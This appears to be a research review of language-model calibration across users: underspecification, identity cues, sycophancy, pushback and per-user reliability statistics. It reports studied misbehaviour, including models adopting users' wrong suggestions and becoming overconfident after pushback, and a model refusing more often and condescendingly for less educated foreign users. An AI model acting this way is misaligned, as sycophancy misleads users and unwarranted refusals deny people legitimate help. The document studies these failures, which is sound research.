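Hou and colleagues treat the disagreement between clarifications as aleatoric uncertainty and tentatively read the remainder as epistemic. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* that some of the remainder can be chance rather than ignorance. If a user asks "Will it rain tomorrow?" and then names the city, a perfect forecaster might still give a 60% chance of rain, and better knowledge of the forecasting rules would not change that.

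They divide the expected loss into three parts. Specification uncertainty is the expected gain from learning what the user meant, epistemic uncertainty is the loss that a better model could avoid, and residual aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain even if the meaning were known and the model were better. Under squared loss, specification uncertainty is the same quantity as Liu and colleagues' added loss from not knowing a person's group, except that possible meanings replace groups.

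Vashurin and colleagues tested how well specification uncertainty and total uncertainty detect underspecified questions, using two small Gemma models and a mixed set of models. On 1,000 matched pairs of intact and damaged questions, specification uncertainty had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.79, but total uncertainty, which is computed without any clarifications, reached 0.73 to 0.78. On AmbigQA, a public collection that includes 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 clear ones, total uncertainty was no better than chance and specification uncertainty reached 0.60 to 0.67. Clarifications therefore helped more on AmbigQA, whose questions researchers had not deliberately damaged, though detection remained poor. Questions with a word cut out may be easier to recognize than the incomplete questions people actually ask, so the clarification rate of 33.7% could also be too optimistic.

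### Agents and stored memories

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, programs that run many web searches and write a long report. One agent used GPT-5.4. The researchers removed scope (such as a place or a period), technical terms or the user's preferences from research questions, and graded each report against the complete question.

Reports on the incomplete questions met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often. With every applicable detail removed, the share of cited documents that supported the report's claims rose by 0.45 percentage points for one agent, DR Tulu-8B, and fell by 2.14 points for the one that used GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant. A confidence score that only checked claims against their sources would therefore hardly reflect the drop in how well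 the reports met the need. The agents often didn't notice that details were missing, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking. They also searched more widely, which doesn't reveal what a particular user wanted.

Stored memory can supply such details if they are still true. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose preferences stayed settled, became doubtful or changed over several conversations. People who judged the assistant's replies nearly always wanted it to act on a settled preference (90.4%) but rarely on a doubtful one (8.5%). With doubtful preferences, they mostly preferred it to ask, check or offer options.

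Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, responded acceptably to settled preferences 83.1% of the time but to doubtful ones only 36.9% of the time. They could recognize a suitable reply, picking one 82.4% of the time when two of the four options were acceptable. When they wrote their own replies, however, they tended to act on the old preference even if it was doubtful. Dey and colleagues' measure, which they call "strategy calibration", assesses the choice of reply and doesn't involve probabilities. But the same tendency could make a model overconfident. Suppose a system remembers that a user lives in Leeds, and the user has since mentioned a new job in Chicago. A model that treats the old address as settled could give the British tax date with high confidence.

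### Changing the patient in a medical question

Other paired experiments add a detail that should make no difference. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence to each of 2,364 multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. The sentence gave the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both, for example "The patient identifies as homosexual." They intended these details to be irrelevant to the diagnosis or treatment, so the right answer stayed the same. Nine models each answered every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. The study measured confidence as 1 minus the normalized entropy of the ten answers, so ten identical answers give a confidence of 1.

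The table shows four of the models. Numbers in brackets are changes after adding the sentence with the word "homosexual". The last column shows the change in accuracy after adding the same sentence with "heterosexual".

| Model | Accuracy, % | Confidence, % | Brier score | Accuracy change with "heterosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.21 (−1.35) | 92.67 (−1.27) | 0.07 (+6.0%) | −0.80 |
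| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43 (−3.05) | 91.49 (−0.13) | 0.12 (+10.8%) | −1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31 (−2.92) | 85.88 (−2.56) | 0.08 (+29.3%) | −1.74 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44 (−7.21) | 74.93 (−5.49) | 0.10 (+32.0%) | −2.65 |

This experiment varies the patient described in the question, not the person asking it. A doctor, a student or a patient could have typed any of the versions. The results show that mentioning identity can affect accuracy, but they don't show that gay users get worse answers.

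The heterosexual version, which serves as a control, lowered accuracy in all four models, so part of the effect seems to come from adding any sentence of this kind. The two versions differed by only about half a point for GPT-5.1, but by more than four points for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model.

A Brier score rises when calibration worsens, but also when outcomes become harder to predict (see the first section). The higher scores are therefore weaker evidence of a loss of calibration than Testoni and Calixto's interpretation suggests. The part of the score that reflects how hard outcomes are to predict equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B, this part rises from 0.132 to 0.151, which would account for most of the increase in the score. For the other three models, it would account for all of the increase.

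A simpler check is to subtract accuracy from confidence. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 3.5 points both with and without the sentence, because confidence fell by almost as much as accuracy. The gap for Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 1.6 to 1.9 points. GPT-4.1-mini clearly failed, losing 3 points of accuracy but almost no confidence, so its gap grew from 13.1 to 16.0 points. These averages don't suggest that confidence generally failed to respond to the sentence, though they can hide errors that cancel out.

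Results were worse without answer options. GPT-5.1 answered 69.25% of the open-ended versions correctly. Adding the sentence lowered its accuracy by 3.81 points, compared with 0.64 for the heterosexual version. Its confidence, already about 21 points too high, fell by only 2.29 points. In one case, the model correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis, but with the sentence added it attributed the failure to HIV, although the vignette contained no evidence of HIV. Its confidence stayed high. Another model graded the open-ended answers and agreed with a clinician 89% of the time.

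The effects of individual attributes did not add up to the effect of combining them. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 2.37 points of accuracy with "homosexual", 1.10 with "Catholic" and 5.58 with both. For OpenBioLLM-70B, the combination lowered accuracy less than "homosexual" alone. A company therefore could not safely correct for gay Catholic patients by adding the corrections for gay patients and Catholic patients. As with the British accountants, it would need data on the combined group.

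### Biographies, dialects and personas

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) varied the asker instead, by putting a short user biography before each question. The biographies differed in education, command of English and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B answered 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions.

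On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers than with no biography. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits. Effects on the science questions were smaller, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Country of origin made little difference for highly educated users of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Claude did worse for users from Iran, but better for users from China than with no biography.

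Accuracy here means the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, so refusals lower it. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when the prompt included no biography. In one reply it called a question too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. A confidence number would be little help to users who are refused, because they receive no answer to judge.

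Poole-Dayan and colleagues found unequal accuracy but didn't measure confidence, so their results don't show whether any confidence signal reflected the difference. They also warn that their generated biographies may be caricatures, which could exaggerate the effect. The models they tested are old. People seldom introduce themselves with a biography, although a memory feature could supply similar details.

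Users can reveal who they are by saying so or through how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared these two cues in more than 24,000 responses from two small open models. In one condition, the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In the other, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. The models had to complete a sentence from Wikipedia on a subject such as race or politics.

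A stated Black identity led to more refusals and to responses that were less similar to the original text. Dialect led to almost no refusals and slightly greater similarity, though the responses were also more negative in tone. Similarity to a Wikipedia sentence is a weak substitute for correctness, and the experiment didn't measure confidence. Only the instruction was in dialect, and it was also much more casual than the standard version, so its tone may have contributed. Even so, the experiment suggests that a demographic group shouldn't be treated as one kind of input, because a Black user who mentions his race could get quite different responses from one who writes in dialect.

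Stating any identity can change a reply. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 medical questions either anonymously or as a patient, a physician or a researcher. Anonymous questions got answers averaging 188 words, while the averages for the three identities ranged from 259 to 268. Answers to patients and physicians didn't differ significantly in length. If Sadi and colleagues had compared only physicians with anonymous users, they might have attributed the extra length to expertise. They measured length but not accuracy, so it's unclear whether the longer answers were better.

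#### Personas for the model

When Xu and colleagues gave models personas, the models' stated confidence changed but their accuracy hardly did. Confidence was higher for an expert persona than for a layman, higher for an Asian persona than for other races, and lower for a female persona than for other gender identities.

If the stated confidence refers to the model's own answers, it shouldn't have changed, because accuracy didn't. But a model playing a layman may be estimating how well a layman would do. Low confidence would then fit the role, and the inconsistency would be in answering as accurately as before. Either way, the number is a poor guide to whether the model's answers are correct. A company that gives its chatbot a character should test calibration with the character in place. These experiments used models from 2024, and they don't show how those models respond to the identity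 of the person asking.

### Suggested answers and pushback

Users also influence a model by telling it what they think. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They added a suggested answer to each question, sometimes with a remark such as "I am about 80% sure I am correct," and varied how often the suggestions were right. As expected, the models' accuracy rose and fell with the share of suggestions that were right.

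Sicilia and colleagues then tried to correct the confidence. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that turns a raw score $z$ into a probability $c$. They added a term for the type of suggestion $u$ (none, no stated certainty, low certainty or high certainty):

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha z + \gamma_u + \delta_u z + \beta$$

Each type of suggestion has its own $\gamma_u$ and $\delta_u$, so it can shift the confidence and change how much the raw score counts. They measured how much of the variation in correctness the resulting confidence explains, relative to always stating the average accuracy. This test included only questions with no suggestion or with one that gave no certainty.

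| Share of suggestions that were right | Ordinary Platt scaling | With the type of suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.47% | 7.34% |
| 25% | 4.74% | 4.85% |
| 75% | 2.62% | 7.32% |
| 100% | 2.00% | 13.14% |

The correction helped most when users were usually right. It needs only the text, which shows whether the user made a suggestion. But Sicilia and colleagues refitted the curve for each row, so each version suits a population with that level of reliability. A curve fitted to users who are right 75% of the time would probably set confidence too high for someone who is right 25% of the time and words suggestions in the same way. A better estimator could sometimes tell from the question whether the suggestion is right. Until then, a user's track record could improve the confidence estimate.

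Pushback after an answer can do more harm to calibration. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models questions, then sent a message meant to change their answers. For Llama 3.1-8B on trivia questions, the expected calibration error of its token probabilities rose from 6.43 to 26.41 percentage points. It also rose by at least 10 points on two other sets of questions. The model had become overconfident. On average over the three sets, the answer changed from right to wrong in 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence increased.

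Zhang and colleagues removed most of this error with a small probe. They trained it on the model's activations so that its output matched the accuracy of groups of similar answers at each turn. On the trivia questions, the probe lowered the error after the persuasive message to 2.31 points. That is encouraging, but a company would need to know how well the probe works when people push back in other ways, or when their objections are correct.

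The effect of pushback also depends on how confidence is measured. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested one kind of follow-up message on Qwen2.5-7B, using 200 trivia questions. On 172 of them, the probability of the answer's tokens rose after the message but the model's stated confidence did not. On 51 of those, stated confidence fell. That fall did not carry over to other model families, and in one of them, Phi-4, stated confidence rose. The same objection from the same user could therefore make one product more confident and another less.

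### A cue in the text is part of the prompt

In all the identity experiments, the researchers wrote the cue into the text, so the model received two different prompts. These experiments can compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy, but they can't test whether the prompt alone is enough to set the confidence, because that question is about different people sending the same prompt.

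A model could therefore do perfectly on all these tests and still be 90% confident in "April 15" for the person in Leeds. A model that fails them isn't using information it already has. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence didn't change when its accuracy fell, even though the sentence that caused the drop was in the prompt. An estimator trained on questions with and without such sentences could learn to lower its confidence estimate when one appears, without any more information about the user.

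A direct test of whether the prompt is enough would keep it fixed and change the answer key. For example, a researcher could take one of Sadi and colleagues' short questions, "Of which tribe was this chief?", and grade the same replies once for people who meant Geronimo and once for people who meant Sitting Bull. The answer and the confidence would be the same both times, but an answer that was right for one group would be wrong for the other. Enough prompts of this kind would show how far correctness can vary between meanings, but finding out how many users have each meaning in mind would take records of real use.

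### Equal confidence or accurate confidence

Suppose two groups ask a model the same questions, and their prompts differ only in a remark about the asker's background. The model answers 90% correctly for one group and 70% for the other. What confidence should it give?

On one view of fairness, irrelevant remarks should not affect a model's output. Testoni and Calixto take this view for medicine, and call for methods that keep both predictions and confidence stable when an identity cue has no clinical relevance. Lower confidence for one group is also harmful in itself. If a hospital sends every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor, that group will wait longer. People in the group may also conclude that their questions are harder or worse, when the fault is in the model.

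Calibration requires a confidence of 0.9 for one group and 0.7 for the other. Reporting 0.9 to everyone would overstate accuracy for the group that already gets worse answers, and its members would trust answers they ought to check. The correction by Sicilia and colleagues applies the same reasoning to cases where users suggest answers, letting confidence vary with the user's behaviour wherever accuracy does.

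The user from the first section would lose 20 units by acting on a wrong answer and 5 by checking, so they should check when confidence is below 0.75. The table shows how much such users lose under each policy if checking always reveals an error.

| Policy | Cost per question, first group | Cost per question, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 for everyone, unequal accuracy | 2 | 6 |
| Confidence 0.9 and 0.7, unequal accuracy | 2 | 5 |
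| Confidence 0.9 for everyone, accuracy 90% for both | 2 | 2 |

Under the first policy, nobody checks the answers, and the second group loses 20 units on 30% of its questions, an average of six units per question. With accurate confidence, that group checks every answer, which lowers its average loss to five units, compared with two for the first group. If the model were equally accurate for both groups, the second group's average loss would also fall to two units, and the same confidence would be correct for everyone.

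So the two views conflict only while accuracy is unequal. Until then, accurate confidence seems better than equal confidence, which hides the lower accuracy from the people it harms. But lowering the confidence doesn't improve the answers, and a company may have less reason to improve them once its calibration figures look good. Anyone who reviews such a system should ask for both accuracy and calibration by group. Requiring only equal confidence would be a mistake, and Testoni and Calixto don't propose it, since they also want predictions to be stable.

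Stability is the right aim only for irrelevant cues, and somebody has to decide which cues those are. Testoni and Calixto advise against simply deleting identity from medical records, because it sometimes matters for care. They also acknowledge that some of the details they added may be statistically associated with particular conditions. In the tax question, the answer should change when the user mentions living in Britain. A model trained to ignore where people come from would get that question wrong for the person in Leeds, even after they had said where they live.

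## Evidence from how different people use the same model

Researchers chose the questions in most of the experiments described so far, but users choose their own, so a model that fails mainly on one kind of question will fail some people more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that any statement of a model's reliability must specify who uses it and under what conditions.

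The argument comes from software engineering. Suppose a spreadsheet program miscalculates every date before 1900 and handles everything else correctly. An accountant might enter such a date once in 10,000 requests and a historian once in five. They run the same program, but its failure probability is 0.0001 for the accountant and 0.2 for the historian. In general,

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P_{\text{op}}(x)\,O(x)$$

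where $P_{\text{op}}(x)$ is the operational profile, the share of the user's requests that are request $x$, and $O(x)$ is 1 if the program fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a language model that samples its answers, $O(x)$ becomes a probability.

The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to its reliability. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, many benchmarks consist of difficult questions that expose a model's faults, so a model's score need not match its failure rate in anyone's actual use.

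Language models also react to wording, so Zhao adds a second layer to the operational profile. Let $P_u(d)$ be how often user $u$ makes request $d$, $K_u(x \mid d)$ how often they put it in the words $x$, and $F_u(x)$ the probability that the reply fails to meet their needs. Then

$$P_u(\text{failure}) = \sum_d P_u(d) \sum_x K_u(x \mid d)\,F_u(x)$$

The earlier example of easy and hard questions showed that a confidence estimator can account for differences in what people send without knowing who the user is. It needs to know the user only if $F_u(x)$ differs between people who send the same prompt. Zhao's claim about reliability can therefore be true even when the prompt alone is enough to set the confidence.

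Zhao acknowledges that the paper is a research proposal and that its method has not been validated. In its main example, which is hypothetical, a company will accept a customer-support system only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The rate estimated from tests is 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the system yet. For a single customer, with far fewer conversations, the bound would be much higher.

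### Reweighting two reading tests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, built a statistical model called HIP-LLM that includes the operational profile. (Zhao is a co-author.) They tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two sets of reading questions. It got 90.9% right on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high school level. For someone whose questions are 90% like BoolQ and 10% like RACE-H, the expected accuracy is

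$$0.9 \times 0.909 + 0.1 \times 0.552 = 0.873$$

With the opposite mix, it is 0.588. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a much smaller difference:

| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 90% BoolQ, 10% RACE-H | 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 84.6% |

HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability of completing the next $n$ tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent, this is $p^n$, where $p$ is the accuracy, so relative differences grow quickly with $n$. GPT-4o would answer ten questions in a row correctly 26% of the time with the first mix and 0.5% of the time with the second. The independence assumption requires each task to start in a new chat without memory, which is not how many people normally use a model.

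The mixes are illustrations rather than measurements of real users. GPT-4o's score of 55.2% is also doubtful, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same test, and elsewhere in the paper Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rank GPT-4o second of the four models on it. If GPT-4o's true score were close to 85%, the mix would matter about as little as it does for Sonnet 4.5.

#### Uncertainty about the prior and the mix

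HIP-LLM starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents the assessor's beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results. Since assessors may disagree about the prior, HIP-LLM tries many. A coin shows how this works. Suppose it lands heads three times in ten tosses. A prior worth two extra heads and two extra tails gives an estimate of 5/14, or 0.36, for the probability of heads. If each of the two extra numbers can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate can be anything from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper has the same example but prints a range of 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

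For the language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried 160 combinations of prior settings for coding and 160 for reading. Each combination produces a probability distribution for the model's accuracy, and HIP-LLM reports the lower and upper limits of these distributions as an envelope. A wide envelope means the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

Uncertainty about the mix of questions could be included in a similar way. If a user's share of RACE-H questions were equally likely to be anything from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's accuracy for that user could be anywhere from 58.8% to 87.3%, even if both test scores were exact. HIP-LLM allows the mix to be a probability distribution in principle, but its theorems treat the mix as fixed. The experiment repeats the calculation for RACE-H shares of 10%, 51.7% and 90%. Each envelope therefore covers uncertainty about the prior and the test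 results, but not about what the user will ask.

A simulation in the same paper only weakly supports the importance of knowing the mix. The true reliability was 0.586. With small samples, a simple Bayesian estimate was off by 0.0127 when it used the proportions of the test data as the mix, and by 0.0078 when it used the true mix. But with samples ten times as large, the true mix gave the larger error, 0.0068 against 0.0047. Some of HIP-LLM's median estimates for the large samples lie outside its 90% intervals, so the table of results probably contains a mistake.

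### How much people's questions differ

Whether a change of mix matters in practice depends on how much real operational profiles differ. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. The sample contained 1.58 million messages that adults sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Use for work was more common among educated people in highly paid professions, so operational profiles vary with occupation.

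OpenAI's newer figures, *Signals individual data* (2026), extend to September 2026 but cover only accounts that individuals manage. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that leaving out OpenAI's enterprise, education and coding products understates use at work and in education. According to *How India uses ChatGPT*, OpenAI releases aggregates, with a delay and privacy safeguards. Such data can describe a country's average profile but not an individual user's.

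Complete histories of individual users are harder to get. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share theirs, which contained 202,590 conversations. Topics differed considerably between countries. Health made up 17.3% of conversations in Brazil and 10.1% in India. Finance and earning money made up 17.7% in India and 3.3% in Nigeria. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic in Pakistan, at 7.2%. The participants were people who do paid online tasks, so they don't represent their countries.

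These differences are much smaller than the change from a 90/10 mix to a 10/90 one. If a model were 10 percentage points less accurate on finance than on everything else, the 14.4-point gap between India and Nigeria would change its average accuracy by only 1.4 points. Individuals probably differ more than national averages do, but demographic data may not reveal how. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared men and women within each country using OpenAI's topic categories, no difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

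The mix of conversations a person has with a model also changes over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months later. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, opinions or reflections rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, and rose for 81% of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. Estimates of how often a model fails for a particular person can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

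Some users do supply the context that a good answer needs. One of the two researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that nearly all contained a request and that the request usually depended on what the person had disclosed. For example, someone in India described a relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. That prompt names the country, unlike the tax question. The researcher read only expressive conversations, and nobody independently checked the findings, so they don't show how often people leave such details out.

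### What usage logs leave out

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that their data don't show whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate. Such logs usually have this limitation. They can be used to estimate $P_u(d)$, but calibration also requires the outcome $Y$ and a confidence for each answer.

*WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, is a partial exception because it includes grades for the chatbot's responses. A response was acceptable if it was accurate and addressed the user's intent, or if it refused and explained why. But a grader has to infer the intent from the log. Someone who saw only "When is my tax return due?" and "April 15" couldn't tell whether the answer was right for the person who asked. Asking users to report errors would help, though the reports would be selective.

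The same study shows why an average over a log may reflect only a few people. The 8% of users who had more than 100 sessions sent 4,722 of the 5,671 typed queries, or 83%. If a confidence score were perfectly calibrated for them and 20 points too high for the other 92% of users, its average over all queries would be only about 3 points too high.

A person's other conversations may help in interpreting a given one. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft usage data, a language model wrote a short profile of each user from all their conversations before classifying each conversation. A profile might show that the user is a student and what they study. It could also help a grader, but it could mislead one when the user is asking for someone else.

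### Wording and the risk of error

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied how the form of a question relates to errors. They describe their 369,837 queries as "real-world", but the queries come from 13 public question-answering datasets, not from logs of people using a model. The researchers put them to a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The method had four steps:

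1. Have a language model label each query for 17 features, such as missing details, complicated clauses and negation.
2. Write six paraphrases of the query and have GPT-4o answer each one.
3. Grade the answers with an automatic score that combines another model's verdict with the overlap in wording between the answer and the answer key.
4. Class the query as safe if no answer fails, borderline if one to three fail, and risky if four or more fail.

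Lack of specificity had the strongest link to errors, multiplying the odds of a worse class by 2.38. For example, if 20% of specific queries were risky, about 37% of otherwise similar vague ones would be. Complicated clauses multiplied the odds by 1.76. Clearly answerable queries had about a third of the odds of those that weren't clearly answerable. Rare words made little difference, although they are known to trouble human readers.

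The 2.38 figure doesn't adjust for differences between datasets, and open-ended questions were riskier than multiple-choice ones. But the direction of the effect held when Watson and colleagues left out any one dataset. It also agrees with the paired experiment by Sadi and colleagues, in which removing the subject of a question lowered accuracy. The same caution about a single answer key applies here. The datasets contain no information about users, so they can't show whether some people write vague questions more often, or whether the same vague question works less well for some people than for others.

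### When people act on the answers

A benchmark measures the model's answer to a complete question. A person may write an incomplete prompt, then misread or reject a good reply. Suppose a model gets 90% of complete questions right and 50% of incomplete ones, and a user leaves out an important detail 30% of the time. The share of correct replies is then

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

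If the user also replaces 15% of the correct replies with wrong answers of their own, and accepts every wrong reply, they end up with the right answer only 66% of the time. A confidence of 0.9 based on the benchmark would overstate how often the replies are correct, and would overstate the user's success rate by even more.

Experiments with participants can measure these losses. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), each participant answered half of a set of multiple-choice exam questions with help from one language model and half without. The researchers also gave the models the exact questions, which lets readers compare people alone, models alone and people using models. The models are too old for their scores to be informative about current systems.

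As participants went on, they phrased fewer of their prompts as questions and included the answer options more often. The researchers supplied the exam questions, but the wording part of the operational profile, $K_u(x \mid d)$, changed within a single study. An estimate from someone's first few prompts might not fit their later ones.

Zhao cites experiments with several older model families in which participants overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. A company that used people's judgments as outcome data would therefore overestimate accuracy, most of all for users who ask difficult questions.

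In a trial, unlike with logs, researchers can give everybody the same task and know the right answer, so differences in results can't come from the choice of task. But participants write their own prompts, so two people with the same task still send different text. Each person also completes too few tasks to measure their individual calibration. And a trial, like a benchmark, usually has a single answer key.

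### Separating the mix from the question

Suppose a model fails the person in Chicago on 10% of requests and the person in Leeds on 30%. The gap could have different causes:

| | Chicago: share of requests | Chicago: failure rate | Leeds: share of requests | Leeds: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: easy questions | 90% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Case 1: hard questions | 10% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
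| Case 2: general questions | 80% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Case 2: tax questions | 20% | 10% | 40% | 60% |

In case 1, the model is equally good for both people on each kind of question, and the person in Leeds simply asks more hard ones. In case 2, the model also does worse for them on tax questions. A standard way to divide the gap is

$$\sum_d \Delta P(d)\,\bar F(d) + \sum_d \bar P(d)\,\Delta F(d)$$

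where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two people and a bar is their average. The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of different failure rates on the same kind of question. In case 1, the mix accounts for all 20 points. In case 2, it accounts for 5 points and the different failure rates for 15.

An estimator that identifies hard questions would remove the miscalibration in case 1. In case 2, its input might need to include the fact that the user lives in Leeds. We can't distinguish the two cases from overall failure rates or from a log that lists topics without outcomes. Anyone who uses a benchmark with one answer key is assuming that $\Delta F$ is zero.

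Even graded logs would not fully settle the matter, because people in Leeds might ask more complicated tax questions. Part of the 15 points would then come from a finer difference in the mix of questions. Comparing identical prompts, as suggested earlier, would avoid this problem. Short questions such as the one about the tax return are the most likely to recur word for word, but they also give a grader the least information about what the person meant.

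## Statistical methods for small groups and what a per-user version would need

Even a company that could grade every answer correctly would have few grades for any one person. Suppose it wants to know how often a user's answers with confidence 0.8 are correct, to within a margin $m$ of 5 percentage points, 95% of the time. If the true rate $p$ is close to 0.8, the number of graded answers it needs is

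$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.16}{0.0025} \approx 246$$

This covers only the 0.8 confidence level. The 0.9 level would require another 138 graded answers, and the 0.5 level another 384. A user who graded five answers a week at the 0.8 level would take 49 weeks, and the company might replace the model before then.

Small samples can also make good calibration look bad. Suppose a confidence of 0.8 is exactly right for a user with 20 graded answers. The user's observed accuracy will still differ from 0.8 by about 7 percentage points on average, by chance. Among 1,000 such users, about 32 would have 12 or fewer correct answers. If a company looked for badly served users by sorting on observed accuracy, lowest first, these 32 would appear near the top of the list even though the model's confidence is right for them.

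Pooling answers across users gives a less precise estimate than the same number of independent answers would, because answers to the same person tend to succeed or fail together. With $n$ answers per user and a within-user correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. For 100 users with 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 answers are as informative as about 690 independent ones, and the margin of error for overall accuracy is 3.0 points instead of 1.8. Grading one answer from each of 2,000 users would avoid this loss of precision but would reveal almost nothing about any individual user.

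### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between a user's own record and the average of all users. If the average accuracy is $\mu$ and the user has $k$ correct answers out of $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{w\mu + k}{w + n}$$

where the weight $w$ is the number of graded answers that the average counts for. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.8 and $w$ is 20. A user with 8 correct answers out of 15 gets an estimate of 24/35, or 0.69. One with 80 out of 150 has the same observed accuracy, 0.53, but gets 96/170, or 0.56, because there is more evidence that the low figure isn't bad luck. The estimate of 0.69 is also less certain, with a standard error of about 8 points compared with 4.

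The weight depends on how much users' true accuracies differ. A weight of 20 implies a standard deviation of about 9 points. If it were only 3 points, the weight would be about 177 and the user with 8 out of 15 would get 0.78. The company can estimate this spread by comparing users' observed accuracies. With 20 answers each and a true spread of 9 points, the observed spread would be about 12 points, because chance adds as much variance as the real differences do. HIP-LLM, described earlier, also starts from a prior, but it combines benchmark results rather than users' records.

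A pooled accuracy would give all of a user's questions the same confidence, so it makes more sense to pool a correction to the score each question already has. On the log-odds scale, where a probability $c$ becomes $\log(c/(1-c))$, moving from 0.80 to 0.69 is a shift of −0.59. The same shift would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.91 and one of 0.65 to 0.51, so the user could still tell easy questions from hard ones.

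### Groups of questions and answers

Researchers have mostly applied these methods to groups of questions, since benchmarks don't contain users. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, do start with two users. One asks about countries and gets two wrong answers, the other asks about politics and gets two right ones, and all four answers have a confidence of 0.8. The calibration error is 0.8 for the first person and 0.2 for the second. In the experiments, however, the groups consist of similar questions and answers:

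1. Represent each question and its answer as a list of numbers that reflects their meaning, and divide the pairs into partitions of similar ones.
2. Fit a hierarchical logistic regression to graded answers. With stated confidence $h$, the log-odds of a correct answer in partition $s$ are $B_0 + U_s + (B_1 + V_s)h$. All partitions share $B_0$ and $B_1$, while $U_s$ and $V_s$ are the partition's own adjustments. Partial pooling keeps these adjustments close to zero in partitions with little data.
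3. Within each partition, sort further answers into bins by confidence, and give each bin the average of its fitted values.

The tests covered two open models and five question sets. The table averages the MMLU results over both models and two ways of asking for confidence. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within partitions.

| Method | Error within partitions |
|---|---|
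| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 0.60 |
| Platt scaling, one curve for all answers | 0.23 |
| Separate bins in each partition, no pooling | 0.20 |
| One curve for all answers, then bins in each partition | 0.17 |
| Hierarchical regression, then bins in each partition | 0.16 |

Partial pooling did better than treating the partitions separately, but a single shared curve followed by binning did almost as well. In the shared-curve method, a partition's own grades affect the result only through that curve. Much of the advantage over Platt scaling may therefore come from binning, and little from learning how the groups differ.

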